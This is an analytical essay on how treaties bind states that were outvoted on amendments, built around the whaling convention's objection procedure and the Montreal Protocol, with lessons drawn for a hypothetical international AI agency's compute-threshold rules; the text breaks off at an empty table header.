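# Binding outvoted states: objection, opt-out and adjustment procedures, and their use for an AI agency's technical rules

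## How a treaty rule comes to bind a state that voted against it

A treaty is a binding agreement between states. Changing one is usually slow, because governments must negotiate the change and each must then ratify it at home, often through a parliament. Some treaties have a quicker procedure for their technical parts, in which a majority of the members votes for a new limit or a longer list and the change takes effect without every member having to ratify it. Treaties differ on whether such a change binds an outvoted state, meaning a member that opposed a change which the required majority adopted. Under the International Convention for the Regulation of Whaling (1946), an outvoted state may object and stay free of the new rule. Under the Montreal Protocol (1987), which phases out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, it has no such right when the members tighten the controls on a chemical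 already on the list.

The founders of an international agency for artificial intelligence would face the same choice. No such agency exists, though there are published draft treaties for one. The agency's rules would depend on numbers and definitions that go out of date quickly, so the founders would want a way to change them by vote. But the United States and China, whose companies and chips account for most frontier AI development, could each leave an agency that outvoted them.

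### The Vienna Convention default

The general rules about treaties are in a treaty of their own, the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, which dates from 1969 and took effect in 1980. Under article 39 the parties may amend a treaty by agreement. Under article 40, whoever proposes an amendment for all the parties must notify all the contracting states, and each of them has a right to take part in the decision and the negotiations. None of them has to accept the result. Article 40(4), in the text that the African human rights institute IHRDA keeps online, is explicit that an amendment does not bind an existing party that declines to join it. (Article 41 covers a narrower case, in which some of the parties change the treaty among themselves alone.)

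Suppose a treaty with three members caps some activity at 100 units, and they negotiate a lower cap of 80. A and B accept it and C does not. The cap of 80 now applies between A and B, while the cap of 100 still applies between C and each of them. If D joins later and does not declare otherwise, it is bound by the cap of 80 towards A and B and by the cap of 100 towards C.

*Final Clauses of Multilateral Treaties* (2003), a United Nations handbook for people who draft treaties, explains that amendments usually bind only the states that accept them, because states are reluctant to take on changes they have not accepted. It also gives a case in which this rule could not work. The parties to the Convention on the Rights of the Child enlarged its expert committee from ten members to eighteen, and the change took effect in November 2002, once two thirds of them had accepted it. Under the convention's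 text, the change bound only the parties that had accepted it, so the committee would have had eighteen members for some states and ten for the rest. The parties instead treated the change as binding on all of them.

All of article 40 applies only where the treaty does not provide otherwise, so a treaty can include a voting procedure that binds even the states that vote against a rule. A state accepts that procedure when it joins, and so consents in advance to rules that have not yet been written.

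### Why limits and lists go into annexes

Governments give this kind of advance consent more readily for details than for principles. This is one reason treaties have technical annexes, separate parts that hold limits, lists and definitions and often have a simpler amendment procedure than the main text. In the early 1980s the UN asked governments and international organizations for their views on such procedures, and its *Treaty-Amending Procedures* collects the replies. Australia wanted to put frequently changing details in annexes so that changes would not have to go through the slow approval that national laws require for a treaty. The secretariat of the OECD, a group of mostly rich market economies, called simplified amendment "virtually indispensable" for technical matters. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear facilities, thought annexes useful for technical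 standards.

Most supporters attached conditions. Australia itself wanted clear limits on the body that makes the changes, and some consideration for the interests of minorities. Mexico would accept changes without full ratification only as an exception, for technical annexes. Spain complained that states were already abusing the practice by setting short deadlines for tacit agreement and adopting new amendments before the old ones were in force, so that governments could lose track of their obligations. Italy thought the proposals presupposed a more centralized world than was likely to emerge. The Council of Europe, the European human rights and treaty-making organization, set the clearest limit. It would use shortcuts, including opt-out notices, only for minor amendments that did not substantially change what states had originally promised.

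An AI agency's annex would contain rules on both sides of that line. It might hold reporting formats, which a majority could rewrite with little burden on any state. It would also define which chips count as AI chips, and a wider definition could bring a whole class of data centres under inspection. And it would probably set a training-compute threshold, a limit on the number of calculations (FLOP) used to train a model, above which the agency monitors or bans the training. Lowering that threshold could turn a lawful training run into a forbidden one. Although the threshold is a technical parameter, changing it could be the most consequential thing the agency ever did, so putting it in an annex does not settle whether a powerful state would agree to be outvoted on it.

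### Adoption, entry into force and coverage

Procedures for changing a treaty look bewilderingly varied, but each of them has to settle three questions.

- **Adoption: who must agree to the change?** It may take every party or only a majority, and the majority may be of all the parties or of those present and voting.
- **Entry into force: what makes it law?** Sometimes a set number of ratifications does, and sometimes a deadline that passes without enough objections.
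- **Coverage: whom does it then bind?** Possible answers are only the states that accept it, every state that does not object, every state that wants to remain a party, or simply everyone.

Whether a rule covers an outvoted state depends largely on how the state's silence is treated. Under the Vienna default, a state that does nothing is not bound. An opt-out clause reverses this. The International Law Commission (2000), the UN's body of legal experts, gave the widely accepted definition of such a clause as one under which a rule binds a state unless the state declares within a certain period that it does not want to be bound.

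Under article V of the whaling convention, a qualified majority can adopt a change, which takes effect when an objection period ends and binds every member that has not objected. Article 2(9) of the Montreal Protocol also lets a qualified majority adopt a change that takes effect after a fixed period, but that change binds every party.

A single treaty can also set different amendment rules for different parts of its text. The United Nations handbook reproduces the relevant clauses of the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996, which has not yet entered into force. One negative vote at an amendment conference defeats a change to the main text. For administrative and technical changes to parts of the verification protocol, the treaty's Executive Council can recommend a change, which is approved if no party objects within 90 days. If a party does object, the proposal goes to the conference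 of all the parties, which also decides whether the change really is technical. An approved change normally binds every party, including any that objected, 180 days after notification.

### What negotiators chose in 691 environmental treaties

The widest count of these designs comes from environmental law. *Treaty amendment procedures* (Bélanger and Morin 2023), a survey in the *Leiden Journal of International Law*, covers 691 multilateral environmental agreements signed between 1857 and 2015. Of these, 335 have provisions on amendment, and the other 356 fall back on the Vienna rules. A treaty can have one procedure for its main text and another for its annexes, so the 335 treaties yielded 491 procedures, 163 of them for annexes alone. Bélanger and Morin coded each procedure on adoption, entry into force and coverage. They found 52 of the 124 possible combinations in use and grouped them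 into four types.

| Type | What a change needs | Position of a reluctant state | Share of procedures | Mean number of amendments per treaty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard Veto | Consent of every party | Can block the change for everyone | About a third | 0.87 |
| Soft Veto | Unanimity or consensus to adopt | Can block adoption, or let it pass and stay out | 20% | 0.62 |
| Soft Majority | A majority | Cannot block the change, can stay out | 39% | 2.75 |
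| Hard Majority | A majority | Must accept the change or leave | 6% | 1.40 |

The Arctic agreement on marine oil pollution is a Hard Veto treaty, since it changes only when all the parties agree in writing and complete their domestic procedures. The treaty on plant genetic resources for food is Soft Veto, since the parties adopt amendments by consensus, but an amendment binds only the states that ratify it, once two thirds have done so. Bélanger and Morin point out that this design encourages empty promises, because a government can avoid the embarrassment of blocking an amendment and then never ratify it. The UN climate convention is Soft Majority, since three quarters of the parties can adopt an amendment if consensus fails, but the amendment binds only those that accept it. By the same definitions, the whaling objection procedure is also Soft Majority, and the ozone adjustment procedure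 is Hard Majority.

Hard Majority procedures are rare, and most are milder than the name suggests. Under the International Tropical Timber Agreement, for example, a member that has not accepted an amendment within 90 days of its reaching the required support ceases to be a party, so the new rule does not bind it. Only 16 of the 30 Hard Majority procedures could bind a state that refused the change and stayed in the treaty, and most of those deal with narrow or minor matters. A few cover important obligations, but Bélanger and Morin found that the parties to those treaties had never amended them. The ozone adjustments, which the parties have used repeatedly to tighten controls, are therefore unusual.

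An opt-out may help a treaty keep up with events, but the last column of the table shows only a correlation, in environmental treaties up to 2015. About 45% of the Soft Majority procedures apply to annexes alone, compared with 25% for the other types, and lists of species or chemicals need frequent revision under any procedure. Soft Majority treaties also have a median of 38 parties, compared with 8 for Hard Veto, and the Hard Majority average is based on only 30 procedures. A count of amendments also doesn't show how many states accepted them.

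The finding more relevant to AI is that a Hard Veto procedure is more likely, and a Hard Majority one less likely, when the United States or Russia is a party. Treaties with Hard Veto procedures also have the widest gaps in economic size between their members. Bélanger and Morin infer that strong states do not want to trade their existing bargaining power for a procedure that can change their obligations without their consent. China, by contrast, leans towards Soft Majority treaties, but this is weak evidence of what it would accept in an AI treaty where it was one of two dominant members. It had signed only 90 of the agreements, against an average of 174 for the states in the comparison, and most of those 90 were large agreements, where majority procedures are common anyway.

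Drafters have sometimes dealt with this problem by giving the strongest states a veto and binding the rest. An amendment to the 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty can bind a party that never accepted it, but each of the original parties, all of them nuclear powers, can block it. Similarly, under Article 108 of the UN Charter, an amendment binds every member once two thirds have ratified it, including the five permanent members of the Security Council.

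### What opt-outs do to a treaty

Letting states stay out of new rules means that members of the same treaty end up with different obligations. The Stockholm Convention on Persistent Organic Pollutants (2001) bans or restricts toxic chemicals that last a long time in the environment, and its conference adds new ones to the annexes. Ordinarily, a new listing binds a party unless the party gives notice within one year that it cannot accept it. A party could also declare, on joining, that no listing would bind it until it had ratified that listing. The United Nations' official status record, *Stockholm Convention on Persistent Organic Pollutants*, lists 18 of the 186 parties as having such a declaration in force, including China, India, Russia, Canada and Australia.

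When Bélanger and Morin counted, the conference had added 20 substances. Australia had accepted none of them, India eight and China eleven. China's figure has risen since, because it ratified the changes adopted in 2015 and 2017 in March 2023. The United Nations record still lists no Australian acceptances. The United States signed the convention in 2001 but never ratified it, so no listing binds it.

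Parties under the ordinary one-year rule have often opted out only temporarily. New Zealand refused the first batch of new listings in 2010 and withdrew its refusal in 2016. The European Union refused a flame retardant in November 2014 because its legislation was not ready, missed its own deadline, and accepted in April 2016. Japan refused two chemicals in 2020 and did not accept the second until February 2025. So a state that has not accepted a listing did not necessarily oppose it. Three further listings took effect on 26 February 2025, according to the Stockholm Convention secretariat. By then Britain had refused all three, Singapore and Thailand two each, and the EU, Norway and Ethiopia one each.

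Whether silence counts as consent seems to matter a good deal. A state that is bound unless it opts out tends to come in eventually, while one that must ratify may never get round to it. The comparison is imperfect, though, because the states that insisted on ratifying each listing may be the ones that expected to refuse, or whose constitutions left them little choice.

Bélanger and Morin suggest measuring how far a treaty has split by counting pairs of states. A treaty with six members has 15 pairs. If one member opts out of a change, the old rule still governs its relations with the other five, so the new rule does not apply to 5 of the 15 pairs. If two opt out, the new rule does not apply to 9 of the 15 pairs, even though four of the six members accepted it.

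This way of counting gives every pair of states the same weight, which suits promises that states owe each other individually, such as opening a market. For a limit on a dangerous activity, the share of the activity carried out by states that are not bound by it matters more. If the United States and China opted out of a new rule in an AI agency with 190 members, only 377 of the 17,955 pairs, about 2%, would remain under the old rule, but so would most of the world's frontier AI development.

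## The whaling convention's objection procedure

The whaling convention's detailed rules are in an annex called the Schedule, which article I of the *International Convention for the Regulation of Whaling* (1946) makes part of the treaty. Each member has one vote in the International Whaling Commission, whatever the size of its fleet.

Under article III, the commission takes most decisions by a simple majority of the members voting, but it needs three quarters of them to change the Schedule, which is the only way to create a new binding rule. A resolution needs only a simple majority, as the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 23–27 September 2024* (2024) notes, and article VI lets the commission make recommendations on anything to do with whales.

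### What three quarters of the members can change

Article V(1) lists what the commission may regulate through the Schedule. The commission can decide which species to protect, when and where whalers may hunt, the minimum and maximum size of the whales they take, and the gear they use. It can also designate sanctuaries, cap the number of whales taken in a season, and set rules for measuring whales, reporting catches and inspecting ships.

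Article V(2) sets four conditions for a change. It must be necessary for the convention's aims, which include both conserving and using whales. It must be based on scientific findings. It may not limit the number or nationality of factory ships or land stations, or give any of them its own quota. And it must take into account the interests of the whaling industry and buyers of whale products.

The convention names no court or panel to decide whether a change meets these conditions. A government that thinks the majority has ignored the science can say so at the meeting, and if it loses the vote, its remedy is to lodge a formal objection.

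The commission can cap the total catch for a season, but the ban on individual quotas prevents it from dividing that total between fleets. One fleet can therefore take the whales that another leaves, and a government that keeps to the cap while a rival ignores it may simply be handing its catch to the rival.

### From notification to entry into force

Most of article V(3) is one very long sentence. Taken in order, it works like this:

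1. The commission notifies every member government of the change. The clock starts with this notice and not with the vote.
2. Each government has 90 days to object. If none does, the change takes effect for all of them when the 90 days end.
3. If any government objects, the change takes effect for nobody for another 90 days, and every other government can use that time to object as well.
4. If an objection arrives late in the second period, the others have at least 30 days from the day the commission receives it. An objection on day 170, for example, keeps the window open until day 200.
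5. The change then takes effect for every government that has not objected. It takes effect for an objector only if and when that government withdraws its objection.

Only an objection received during the second 90 days triggers the 30-day extension, so the extension can't repeat. Even if an objection arrives on day 180, the process ends about 210 days after the notice.

The extra time lets governments see who has objected before they decide whether to object. A whaling state might accept a low catch limit as long as its competitors do, and change its mind when one of them opts out. Something like this may have happened in 1964, after Japan objected to a change that closed the last waters where whalers could still kill blue whales. The whaling commission's secretary told the other governments of Japan's objection on 1 October, according to official letters reprinted by the Marine Mammal Commission,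 a US government agency. The Soviet Union also objected and later withdrew its objection, according to a letter in the same collection. We can only guess whether it objected because Japan had.

An objecting state does not have to give reasons, offer a substitute measure or get anyone's approval, as it would under some later treaties. It can object even if it did not vote against the change. It can also object to only part of a rule. The International Whaling Commission's *International Convention for the Regulation of Whaling, 1946 Schedule* (2014) records that Japan objected to the Southern Ocean whale sanctuary only as it applied to Antarctic minke whales.

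An objection covers only the change it names, so a government may need more than one. Norway objected to the moratorium on commercial whaling, which set all commercial catch limits at zero. It also objected to a separate decision that put minke whales in the north-east Atlantic into a protected category, because the Schedule forbids commercial whaling of any stock in that category. Without the second objection, that ban would have bound Norway despite its objection to the moratorium.

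A government can withdraw its objection at any time, and the rule then binds it. But article V gives it no way to object again, or to object for the first time after the objection period has closed.

On the face of the text, a government that objects to a new seasonal catch limit may have no limit at all. An objector would normally stay under the old rule, but the Schedule sets many catch limits for a named season, and last season's limit does not apply to this one. An AI treaty could avoid this by giving a training-compute threshold no expiry date, so that a state that rejected a lower threshold would still be bound by the previous one.

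### A routine change: the Greenland limits of 2014

Most changes to the Schedule are much smaller than a whaling ban. In September 2014 the commission met in Portorož, Slovenia, and set new limits for Greenland's Indigenous hunters, who may take whales for local consumption. The limits for 2015 to 2018 totaled 207 whales a year, most of them minke whales. The same package moved forward the season dates in the tables that set commercial whaling limits at zero.

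The Greenland proposal passed by 46 votes to 11, with three abstentions, according to *Whaling*, an AFP report carried by Digital Journal. It needed three quarters of the 57 yes and no votes, which meant at least 43. The South China Morning Post's *IWC gives indigenous Greenlanders go-ahead to kill hundreds of whales* reported that European Union support had helped the proposal pass and that most of the votes against came from Latin America.

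The International Whaling Commission's *Amendments to the Schedule of the International Convention* (2014), a pair of official circulars, gives the dates that followed. The secretariat notified members on 7 October 2014 and set the first objection period to end on 4 January 2015. The Czech Republic objected in time, which opened a second period. That period ended on 4 April 2015 without further objections, and the changes took effect that day for every member except the Czech Republic. One member's objection thus delayed the changes for all the others by three months, and Greenland's limits for 2015 did not become law until a quarter of the year had passed.

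The Czech Republic's likely reason for objecting is that Czech law requires a domestic approval that takes longer than 90 days, and the government does not want to be bound before it has that approval. It does not seem to have disliked the limits. In an opening statement to the 2014 meeting, the EU member states in the commission, including the Czech Republic, described the Greenland proposal as part of a package with a resolution of their own.

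The best evidence for this comes from a different treaty, an agreement on migratory waterbirds that also gives its members 90 days to refuse changes to its annexes. The Czech Republic entered a reservation to changes adopted in September 2022 and explained that it could not complete its internal approval within the 90 days (UNEP/AEWA Secretariat, 2024). It withdrew the reservation in early 2024.

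The Czech Republic's record in the whaling commission fits the same pattern. On 16 June 2011 it withdrew its objections to the changes from three successive meetings, according to the International Whaling Commission's *Amendments to the Schedule Adopted at the 63rd Annual Meeting* (2011). That looks more like a government catching up on paperwork than one that had changed its mind three times, but the record doesn't prove this, because article V doesn't require a government to give reasons. The drawback of not requiring reasons is that other members can't easily tell a state that needs more time from one that intends to break the new limit.

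Holding objections of this kind may regularly cause delay. The changes adopted in July 2011 only updated the season dates. The first period for them ended on 25 October 2011, but they did not take effect until 23 January 2012, according to the International Whaling Commission's *The Schedule* (2011). An objection would produce the same delay of exactly 90 days.

The Latin American states that had voted against the Greenland hunt did not object to the 2014 change, and objecting would have done them little good. An objection frees the objector from a restriction but doesn't take away a permission that the new rule gives to others. The procedure therefore does almost nothing for a state that finds a rule too lax. In an AI agency, a state that voted against raising the training-compute threshold and lost could keep to the old threshold at home, but it could not stop larger training runs elsewhere.

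### The moratorium of 1982

The commission adopted its best-known change to the Schedule, paragraph 10(e), in 1982. It sets catch limits for commercial whaling of all stocks at zero for the 1985/86 open-sea season, the 1986 coastal season and thereafter. The commission was to keep the provision under review, based on the best scientific advice. By 1990 at the latest, it was to assess the provision's effects on whale stocks and consider setting other limits.

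Formally, the moratorium is a use of the ordinary power to cap a season's catch, with the cap set at zero. But it overrides the rest of paragraph 10, which sorts whale stocks into categories by their condition and permits commercial whaling of the healthier ones. This made it a much bigger step than the usual adjustment of catch limits, although it went through the same procedure.

The vote was 25 to 7, with 5 abstentions. According to a legal article, *The International Whaling Commission and the North Atlantic Marine Mammal Commission* (1995), Brazil, Iceland, Japan, Norway, Peru, South Korea and the Soviet Union voted no, and Chile, China, the Philippines, South Africa and Switzerland abstained.

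Article III counts only the members voting, so the five abstentions were excluded. The moratorium needed three quarters of the remaining 32 votes, or 24, and received 25 (78%). If the abstentions had counted, the proposal would have failed with 25 of 37 (68%). It would also have failed if two of the abstaining states had voted no, since 25 of 34 is slightly under 74%.

The high majority requirement did not protect the whaling states, because they were a small part of the membership. The same article points to the crucial role of developing countries, and the 25 included Antigua, Belize, Kenya, Oman and the Seychelles. An AI agency that gave each member one vote would have a similar problem. The United States and China would have two votes between them, so the other members could easily outvote them even under a three-quarters rule.

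Japan, Norway, Peru and the Soviet Union, four of the seven states that had voted no, then objected. All four did so within the prescribed period, according to the International Whaling Commission's notes to the Schedule, and paragraph 10(e) took effect for everyone else on 3 February 1983. If no late objection extended the timetable, the first objection period would have ended 90 days earlier, in early November 1982. At least one of the four must have objected by then, and the others by 3 February.

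The zero limits first applied in the 1985/86 season. Peru had withdrawn its objection on 22 July 1983, so the position by then was as follows.

| Members | Vote in 1982 | Objection | Bound when the zero limits began? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japan, Norway, Soviet Union | No | Yes, still standing | No |
| Peru | No | Yes, withdrawn in July 1983 | Yes |
| Brazil, Iceland, South Korea | No | None | Yes |
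| Chile, China, Philippines, South Africa, Switzerland | Abstained | None | Yes |
| The 25 states in the majority | Yes | None | Yes |

Brazil, Iceland and South Korea voted against the measure but were still bound by it because they did not also object. Brazil and Iceland can hardly have been unaware of the procedure, since both had recently objected to a ban on killing minke whales with the cold grenade harpoon. The ban took effect for other members in March 1982.

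Their silence had lasting consequences, because undoing a change to the Schedule takes the same three-quarters majority as making it. The 1995 article notes that the moratorium's text called for a reassessment but did not require the members to approve it again. If the members never agreed on a new limit, the zero limit would simply continue. With the 32 votes of 1982, nine states would have been enough to keep it in place against the wishes of the other 23. A government that let the objection period pass could therefore not count on the promised review to release it. The three that kept their objections did not need the review at all. (Japan later withdrew its objection in stages.)

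### Why outvoted states have a right to object

The convention's terms suggest that one aim of its drafters was to let governments change the rules quickly. The preamble to the *International Convention for the Regulation of Whaling* mentions an earlier international agreement, from 1937, and two protocols to that agreement, signed in 1938 and 1945. A commission that could change the Schedule by vote would spare governments from negotiating another protocol whenever they wanted new limits.

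But the drafters also needed the whaling states to join. Under article X, the convention could not take effect until six governments had ratified it, including the Netherlands, Norway, the Soviet Union, Britain and the United States, so any of these five could have blocked it by staying out. It would have been a lot to ask a government with a large whaling fleet to let three quarters of the other members set its catch, with no way to refuse. The right to object was probably one of the concessions needed to get the power to vote on limits at all. Two of the five, Norway and the Soviet Union, used it against the moratorium.

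The exit clause supports this reading. Under article XI, a member can leave on 30 June of any year if it gives notice by 1 January. Every other member then has a month from receiving the notice to announce that it will leave on the same date. Like the extra time for objections, this reflects the idea that no government should have to keep to the limits after a competitor has freed itself from them. The clause also shows how much easier it is to object than to leave. An objection within the first 90 days prevents a new limit from ever applying to that government, while a government that just misses the January deadline has to wait almost 18 months to leave.

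The obvious criticism of the procedure is that the states most likely to object are the ones whose behaviour the rule is meant to change. The 1995 article describes the quotas as "effectively, guidelines", which is about right for a member willing to object but wrong for one that stays silent, since the quota binds it. The article also records that Japan and the Soviet Union objected to the minke whale quota for 1973–74 and then exceeded it.

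The best argument for the right to object is that it lets a state reject one rule without rejecting the whole treaty. An objector still has to send in its catch statistics, punish its whalers for breaking the rules it has accepted, and follow the rest of the Schedule. It keeps its vote, and it can accept the disputed rule later by withdrawing the objection, as Peru did within six months of the moratorium's entry into force. The value of the right to other members depends on what the objector would have done without it. If it would have left the convention, the right keeps it partly regulated, but if it would have complied reluctantly, the right lets it kill whales that the rule would have protected, and the other members gain nothing in return.

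## What became of the states that objected to the whaling moratorium

When the zero catch limits began in the 1985/86 season, Japan, Norway and the Soviet Union still had objections in place, so the convention did not require them to stop whaling. By 1988 all three had stopped commercial whaling anyway. Norway resumed in 1993 and still hunts under its objection. Japan withdrew its objection, hunted for three decades under an exemption for scientific research, and left the commission in 2019. Iceland, which had voted against the moratorium but not objected, left in 1992 and rejoined ten years later with a disputed opt-out.

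### American pressure on the objectors

An objection exempted a state from the moratorium under the whaling convention but did not protect it from American sanctions, because the two relevant US laws apply whether or not a country has broken a rule that binds it. Under the Pelly Amendment of 1971, the US Secretary of Commerce certifies to the president that a country's nationals are diminishing the effectiveness of an international fishery conservation programme, and the president may then ban fish imports from that country. For whaling, the Packwood-Magnuson Amendment of 1979 also requires the government to cut a certified country's fishing allocation in US waters by at least half.

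The United States had used this kind of pressure on objectors before the moratorium. *The International Whaling Commission and the North Atlantic Marine Mammal Commission* recounts that the United States certified Japan and the Soviet Union in 1974 for exceeding the 1973–74 minke whale quota, and that both then agreed to keep to the next season's quotas. In 1979 the threat of certification led Spain to observe a fin whale quota it had objected to.

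Japan came under the same pressure over the moratorium. In November 1984 it agreed to withdraw its objection and end commercial whaling by 1988, and the United States agreed not to certify it in the meantime. Conservation groups sued, arguing that the law obliged the secretary to certify Japan, and won in two lower courts. In *Japan Whaling Association v. American Cetacean Society* (1986), the Supreme Court reversed those rulings by five votes to four. The majority held that Congress had not required the secretary to certify every country that exceeded the commission's quotas, so the secretary could reasonably prefer a deal that would end Japan's commercial whaling. The dissenters thought that whaling above the quotas diminished the programme's effectiveness by definition.

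The other two objectors gave way at about the same time. The United States certified the Soviet Union in 1985 and halved the Soviet fishing allocation, and Soviet commercial whaling ended in 1987. The United States certified Norway in 1986, and Norway suspended commercial whaling after the 1987 season.

The United States soon lost its leverage over Japan. *The "Whale War" Between Japan and the United States* (Sumi 1989), a law professor's defence of the Japanese position, notes that by 1988 Japan had no fishing allocation left in US waters. When President Reagan imposed the Packwood-Magnuson penalty that April, this time over Japan's research whaling, there was therefore no allocation to cut. He could have banned imports of Japanese fish but chose not to, and no later president has imposed such a ban on a whaling state. Japan had given up a permanent legal right partly to protect fishing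 access that it lost within four years, and article V gave it no way to recover that right.

### Japan: permits in place of an objection

Japan had another way to keep whaling. Article VIII of the convention lets each government issue permits to its own nationals to kill whales for scientific research. The government decides how many whales may be killed, and the commission can criticize the permits but can't refuse them.

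According to Sumi, Japan first proposed to kill 825 minke whales and 50 sperm whales a year in the Antarctic. The commission recommended that Japan hold off. Japan cut the plan to a "feasibility study" of at most 300 minke whales, failed to persuade the commission's scientists, and sent the expedition in December 1987. Members then voted by post, 19 to 6 with two abstentions, to ask Japan to stop. The expedition killed 273 whales that season.

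Sumi argues that this was not commercial whaling, because a non-profit institute ran it and put the proceeds from the meat back into research. He also says it supplied data that scientists could not get any other way, such as the ages of the whales. Opponents thought Japan was continuing its commercial hunt under another name. The programme grew well beyond a feasibility study. Japan's permit catches peaked at 1,243 whales for 2005, counting the Antarctic season that began that year, according to the International Whaling Commission's catch records.

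Australia took Japan to the International Court of Justice in 2010. In *Whaling in the Antarctic* (March 2014), the court ruled by twelve votes to four that the permits for Japan's then-current Antarctic programme were not "for purposes of scientific research". It accepted that the programme involved science, but found that the number of whales Japan planned to kill was not reasonable in relation to the programme's stated aims. The court therefore held that the exemption did not apply and that Japan had breached the moratorium.

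That finding was possible only because Japan had withdrawn its objection. In 2013 Norway killed 594 whales in an openly commercial hunt, more than Japan killed under all its permits. Norway's objection meant that this hunt did not breach the moratorium.

Japan caught no whales in the Antarctic in 2014/15. It then started a new programme, under which it caught 333 to 335 minke whales in each of the next four seasons. In October 2015 it also excluded disputes over marine living resources from the cases it would let the International Court of Justice decide.

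The permits never gave Japan the commercial quota it had been requesting for its coastal whaling towns since the 1980s. In 1993 the commission turned down a request for about 50 minke whales, as the Los Angeles Times' *Japan, Norway Fret as Whaling Ban Holds* reported. By 1998 Japan had made such a request every year for a decade, and it lost that year's vote by 12 to 17, according to the International Whaling Commission (1999). Approval required a three-quarters majority.

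In September 2018, at a meeting in Florianópolis, Brazil, Japan proposed changing how whaling was regulated. AWI's *2018* (2018), an American animal welfare group's account of the meeting, reports that the proposal would have set catch limits for certain species, created a committee on sustainable whaling, and amended the convention so that a simple majority could change quotas. The members rejected it by 41 votes to 27.

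Japan announced in December that it would leave, and its exit took effect on 30 June 2019. It resumed commercial whaling the next day, but only in its own waters, and gave up the Antarctic hunt. Leaving freed Japan from the moratorium and every other rule in the convention, but its recorded catch fell from 640 whales in 2018, including the Antarctic season that began that year, to 307 in 2020.

An AI treaty could easily create a similar loophole. If it let each government exempt training runs above the compute threshold by declaring them research, a state with no right to opt out could get much the same result by issuing itself research permits.

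### Norway: commercial whaling inside the commission

Norway killed 289 minke whales under scientific permits between 1988 and 1994. It never withdrew its objections, so it could resume commercial whaling without changing its legal position.

Norway resumed commercial whaling after the commission's 1993 meeting. The commission had kept the moratorium at that meeting, although its scientific committee had said that whalers could take limited numbers of minke whales without depleting the stocks. Fourteen members expressed "profound regret" at Norway's plans. That year Norway killed 157 whales commercially and 69 under permits.

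The United States certified Norway in August 1993. In October President Clinton asked for a list of possible sanctions but put off imposing any, and none followed. Private boycotts did not change Norway's policy either. A foreign ministry official quoted in *The International Whaling Commission and the North Atlantic Marine Mammal Commission* said that most of the hundreds of boycotts under way in the United States at any time had a negligible effect. European Union law protects whales, so joining the EU might have forced Norway to stop whaling, but Norwegians voted against membership in November 1994.

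As an objector, Norway sets its own quotas. It uses a formula for safe catch limits that the commission's scientists developed after the moratorium, but it has chosen for itself the setting that decides the result. This setting, the tuning level, is roughly the share of the original whale population that the formula aims to leave in the long run. According to the campaign group EIA, Norway began with 0.72, the most cautious level the scientists had offered. It switched to 0.66 in 2003, when keeping 0.72 would have cut its quota sharply, and to 0.60, the least cautious level, in 2005.

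Lately this has hardly affected the catch, because Norwegian whalers don't fill their quota. The 2026 quota rose by 235 to 1,641 minke whales, which the authorities attributed largely to unused quota from earlier seasons, according to IceNews' *Norway faces concerns as whaling quota increases for 2026* (2026). The whalers caught 418 that season, as Rhein-Zeitung's *Walfang in Europa* (2026) reported in September.

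### Iceland: leaving and coming back

Iceland had not objected, so the moratorium bound it from the start. Iceland killed 362 whales under scientific permits between 1986 and 1989. In 1992 it left the commission and joined Norway, Greenland and the Faroe Islands in setting up a rival body, the North Atlantic Marine Mammal Commission.

Iceland does not appear to have resumed commercial whaling at that point, although the moratorium no longer bound it. The International Whaling Commission's table, which includes catches by non-members, lists no Icelandic catch from 1990 to 2002. In 1994 Iceland indicated that it would rejoin the Commission before resuming whaling. One possible reason is that states must work through the appropriate international organizations on whales under the law of the sea, which makes hunting from outside them harder to defend.

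When Iceland sought to rejoin, it could no longer object to the moratorium, because the period for objecting had closed nearly twenty years earlier. It therefore attached a reservation, a statement, made on joining a treaty, that the state does not accept part of it. Under the Vienna Convention, a reservation to the founding treaty of an international organization normally needs the organization's acceptance. The commission refused to accept Iceland's reservation in 2001, but in October 2002 it voted 19 to 18 to readmit Iceland with the reservation.

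Many members still dispute the reservation because, if a state can leave and return with a reservation, the 90-day deadline for objecting means little. In Iceland's favour, the convention does not forbid reservations, and the body entitled to decide accepted this one, though only by a single vote. As a concession, Iceland also promised in the reservation not to allow commercial whaling before 2006. It resumed that year and had killed 1,454 whales under the reservation by the end of 2022.

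An AI treaty with an opt-out deadline would need to stop states from escaping a rule by leaving and rejoining with a reservation. It could forbid reservations altogether, or require a state that rejoins to accept every rule that bound it when it left.

### The commission and the whalers in 2026

The commission held its latest meeting in Hobart, Australia, in September and October 2026, with more than 60 of its 89 members attending. A proposed whale sanctuary in the South Atlantic fell four votes short of the required three-quarters majority, according to Rhein-Zeitung's *«Bittere Bilanz» in Hobart* (2026), and Norway repeated that whales must in principle be open to use. The moratorium remains in force. In 2024, Antigua and Barbuda, which has no whaling industry, withdrew a proposal to overturn it, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Plan to overturn commercial whaling moratorium sinks in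 Peru*. In Hobart, the country again proposed weakening the moratorium.

Conservation groups believe Japan influenced this. OceanCare's *NGOs appellieren an Tropenparadies Antigua und Barbuda* reports that when someone asked Antigua and Barbuda's commissioner about a deal with Japan in 2024, he pointed to more than $200 million of Japanese support over two decades and asked whether that was wrong. His answer suggests, but doesn't prove, that Japan paid for votes.

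Japan may have kept some influence, but its exit removed one certain vote from the minority that blocks new restrictions. In 2018 the sanctuary proposal received 39 votes for and 25 against. In 2024 it received 40 for and 14 against, according to The Maritime Executive's *IWC Member States Block Plans to Restart Commercial Whaling* (2024), and would have passed if one opponent had switched sides. Attendance varies between meetings, so Japan's absence explains only part of the change. Still, a state that leaves makes it easier for the others to adopt rules it dislikes, which may matter to it if it later wants to return.

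Japan authorized its whalers to kill up to 412 whales in 2026, according to WAMC's *Iceland may stop whaling* (2026). In 2025 they caught 88 of the 144 minke whales they were allowed, according to Japan Today's *Japan lands 1st catch of year as whaling season begins off Hokkaido*.

Iceland resumed whaling in June 2026 after two years without a hunt. The country's marine research institute had recommended limits of 150 fin whales and 168 minke whales (The Straits Times, *Iceland kills first whales since 2023, resuming commercial hunt*, 2026). Whalers caught 93 fin whales that season (Iceland Review, *Iceland’s Whaling Season Ends After 93 Fin Whales*, 2026). It could be one of the last seasons, because the government plans to ban whaling. It had planned to introduce the bill in the autumn, but now says it will do so next spring. The last active whaling company expects to survive this attempt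 as it did earlier ones (Gronholt-Pedersen, *Iceland's Last Whaling Company Shrugs Off Threat Of Permanent Ban*, 2026).

### Did the objections empty the moratorium?

The International Whaling Commission publishes every catch since the moratorium began, sorted by legal basis. The following totals add up its annual figures to 2022, leaving out Indigenous subsistence hunts.

| Legal basis | Whales killed | By state |
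|---|---|---|
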